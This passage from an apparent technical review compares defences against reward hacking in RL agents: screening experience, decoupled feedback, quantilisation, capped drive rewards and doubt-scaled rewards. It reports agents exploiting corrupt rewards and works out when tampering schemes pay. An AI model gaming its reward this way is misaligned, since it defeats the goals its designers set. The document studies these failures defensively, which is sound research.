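| Ant | Run forward | A sensor fault pays a bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed |
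| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A sensor fault pays a bonus for running fast with the front end low |

Over ten runs per environment, the screened agents did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with the same algorithms but without screening exploited the faulty rewards.

Screening may explain only part of the agents' success. All the agents began with experience that contained no hacking, and the researchers also tested simpler agents that never updated their initial reward predictions and stored every experience. These agents matched the ones trained on true reward in five of the seven environments. They failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward. They also failed in Tomato Watering, but the screened agent there also had a simulator that the bucket could not affect, so the clearest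 evidence for screening comes from Absent Supervisor alone.

The method is also sensitive to the length of the simulation. When the researchers used much shorter simulations, the screening sometimes favoured the hacking copy, because the honest copy first had to cross states with low reward. At γ = 0.95, which the grid-world agents used, 30 steps cover 79 per cent of the discount weight. At γ = 0.99, they cover only 26 per cent, and the agent would have to simulate about 153 steps to cover the same share (own calculation). For the remaining weight, the agent relies on value estimates that it did not learn from the copies' behaviour. A lower γ reduces the number of steps the agent has to simulate, but it also gives less weight to rewards that honest work earns late.

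Screening's main weakness is that it preserves whatever the agent already values. In the boat race, an agent that had learned to predict reward for hitting targets would accept experiences that taught it to circle the lagoon. In Box Moving, screening gave no protection without the initial hack-free experience. Screening also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

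An agent can preserve its reward function and screen its experience and still not know what the true reward is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the house robot can learn about the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor fails. In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about the reward in one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

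Suppose that information about rewards is reliable except in at most q states, where the agent's senses may distort it. If the agent can learn the shower's reward from more than 2q states, at most q of the reports are wrong. More than q are right, and these all agree, so the majority gives the true reward. With one corrupt state, for example, three observation points are enough. A single observation point is enough if the designer has made it safe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, so the majority condition holds only if no state is corrupt.

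If every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can always travel between states, some policy learns all the true rewards in finite expected time. The regret per step of an agent that maximises expected true reward then tends to zero. Without decoupled feedback, the same kind of agent could lose 0.9 per step in the earlier ten-state example.

However, a discounting agent may not consider the checks worth the time, so this protection is stronger when the agent is more patient. Suppose the robot believes that showering is equally likely to have a true reward of 1 or 0, and it can earn 0.5 per step by cleaning. If it spends m steps without reward to find out which is true, it can then choose the better option, for an expected 0.75 per step. Checking is worthwhile if 0.75·γᵐ is above 0.5, so the robot will spend up to seven steps on it at γ = 0.95 and up to 40 at γ = 0.99 (own calculation).

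Some sources of feedback meet the majority condition more easily than others. Stories about human behaviour can describe almost any state, and the agent can receive them in many places. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is in a safe laboratory. Watching a person act mostly reveals the value of nearby states, so the agent may observe a given state's value from too few places to meet the condition.

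The main weakness is that a majority vote corrects only errors that depend on where the agent is. A supervisor who wrongly thinks showering is useful gives the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens when the agent's actions can change which states are corrupt.

### Choosing at random among good states

An agent that cannot cross-check its rewards can still avoid over-optimising them. A quantilising agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. An ordinary agent would go to the state with the highest observed reward, even if that reward was corrupt.

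Suppose that there are N states and at most q are corrupt. Suppose also that high rewards are common, in the sense that at least a share 1−δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. At least (1−δ)·N states then qualify for the random choice. In the worst case, q of them have a true reward of 0 and the rest have exactly δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

δ·(1 − q/((1−δ)·N)).

A higher threshold δ raises the reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to

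1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1 per cent are, and 0.53 if 10 per cent are. With two corrupt states out of ten, it is 0.69, whereas the two Bayesian agents can lose 0.9 (own calculation).

Random actions do not give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, whatever its discount factor and rate of random actions. The quantilising agent chooses between the two states, so the number of actions leading to each makes no difference.

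In the grid simulation, Q-learning earned an average true reward of less than 0.01. With four goal tiles, quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, although results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, they averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The one-goal results do not fit the definition of a quantilising agent. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile exceed each threshold, so the agent should choose the goal half the time and average about 0.45 (own calculation). The simulated agents may not always have found the goal tile before choosing.

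The regret limit concerns the long run and does not involve discounting. A designer could add discounting by having the agent choose among plans with a discounted average reward of at least δ. With δ = 0.8, a scheme that earns nothing during its setup would qualify only if the setup took at most four steps at γ = 0.95, or 22 at γ = 0.99 (own calculation). The same cap on setup time would apply to honest projects.

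Quantilisation depends on corrupt options being rare. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a threshold slightly below the maximum would admit many ways of winning. If tampering yields far more reward than any honest plan, the threshold has to be much lower, and the agent gives up more observed reward. The method is also hard to apply where an agent can't earn high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues extend it to such environments, but their limit can be weak there, and the general version requires evaluating every fixed policy, which is impractical.

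### Capping the total reward

Permanent control of a reward of 1 per step is worth 20 to an agent with γ = 0.95 and 1,000 to one with γ = 0.999. A cap on total reward removes the more patient agent's larger gain. Metoyer used such a cap in the November 2026 study described earlier, in which agents had to find a key and unlock a door. The agents had three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The sum of their squares, called the drive, therefore started at 0.75, and the reward at each step was the fall in drive during that step.

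Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so their total cannot exceed 0.75. Letting a need grow and then relieving it cannot produce a net gain under discounting, because the loss comes first. Including the reward for reaching the goal, the best solutions Metoyer computed for agents with the reset action were worth at least 1.46 at γ = 0.99, about twice the maximum for any behaviour that never reaches the goal.

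Even so, the agents with the reset action rarely learned the task. Agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal solved it in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also had the capped reward and the reset action solved it in one, so a reward that the agent could give itself was worse than no extra reward. In a second task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, agents with the reset action succeeded in none of 20 runs, while agents without it succeeded in all 20.

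These agents had not learned to press the reset constantly. In the four settings for the first task, they typically pressed it on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for an agent acting at random. When replayed, the trained agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the capped reward. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that nearly random behaviour already earns most of this reward, and that these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

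One of Metoyer's experiments lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to test its effect on a different exploit, in which agents without the reset repeatedly picked up and dropped the key to relieve a need. Metoyer predicted that the change would reduce the number of runs with this behaviour to at most two in ten, but it stayed at seven. Ten runs are too few to rule out a smaller effect, though they showed none. The main weakness of a cap is that it does not ensure a learning algorithm will find the best policy.

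### Scaling reward by doubt

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses the word "discounting" for a reduction that depends on doubt and has nothing to do with delay. The agent keeps several separate estimates of each action's value and also receives several ratings of the action, which simulated annotators provide in the experiments. Disagreement within either group counts as doubt. The agent divides the action's average estimated value by

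1 + λ·(doubt),

where λ sets how strongly doubt counts. Singha also analyses a version that scales only the immediate reward and leaves γ unchanged. The standard proof that value estimates converge still works for this version, and the agent looks as far ahead as before.

In a 10 × 10 grid, the agent could reach a goal worth 10 or visit three traps with a misleading reward of 4 each. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a fall of 94 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives only 10 visits for the same grid size, so the exact figures are uncertain. Average reward per episode also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Much of this fall was intended, because the traps had supplied most of the standard agent's reward. But an agent that regularly reached the goal should have earned around 10, so Singha's agent probably seldom reached it (own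 calculation).

The method assumes that doubt is greatest where the reward is most wrong. The house robot's shower breaks this assumption because it returns the maximum reward every time, so the value estimates soon agree. If the annotators share the mistake, the shower keeps its full value of 1. With λ = 1, honest work worth 0.9 with a doubt of 0.2 would fall to 0.75, so scaling by doubt would widen the shower's advantage (own calculation).

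If the agent does doubt corrupted reward, the protection can hold at every horizon. Suppose doubt reduces a corrupted reward of 1 to w, while honest work keeps its full value r. A slow scheme is worth w times the tail weight, and a temporary high is worth w times the remaining weight. Neither is worth more than w, so if w is below r, the agent refuses both under every discount function. If w is above r, the agent's choice again depends on its discount function. With r = 0.5 and w = 0.6, an agent with γ = 0.95 refuses any scheme that takes four or more steps to set up. Without doubt, the same agent refuses only schemes that take 14 or more (own calculation).
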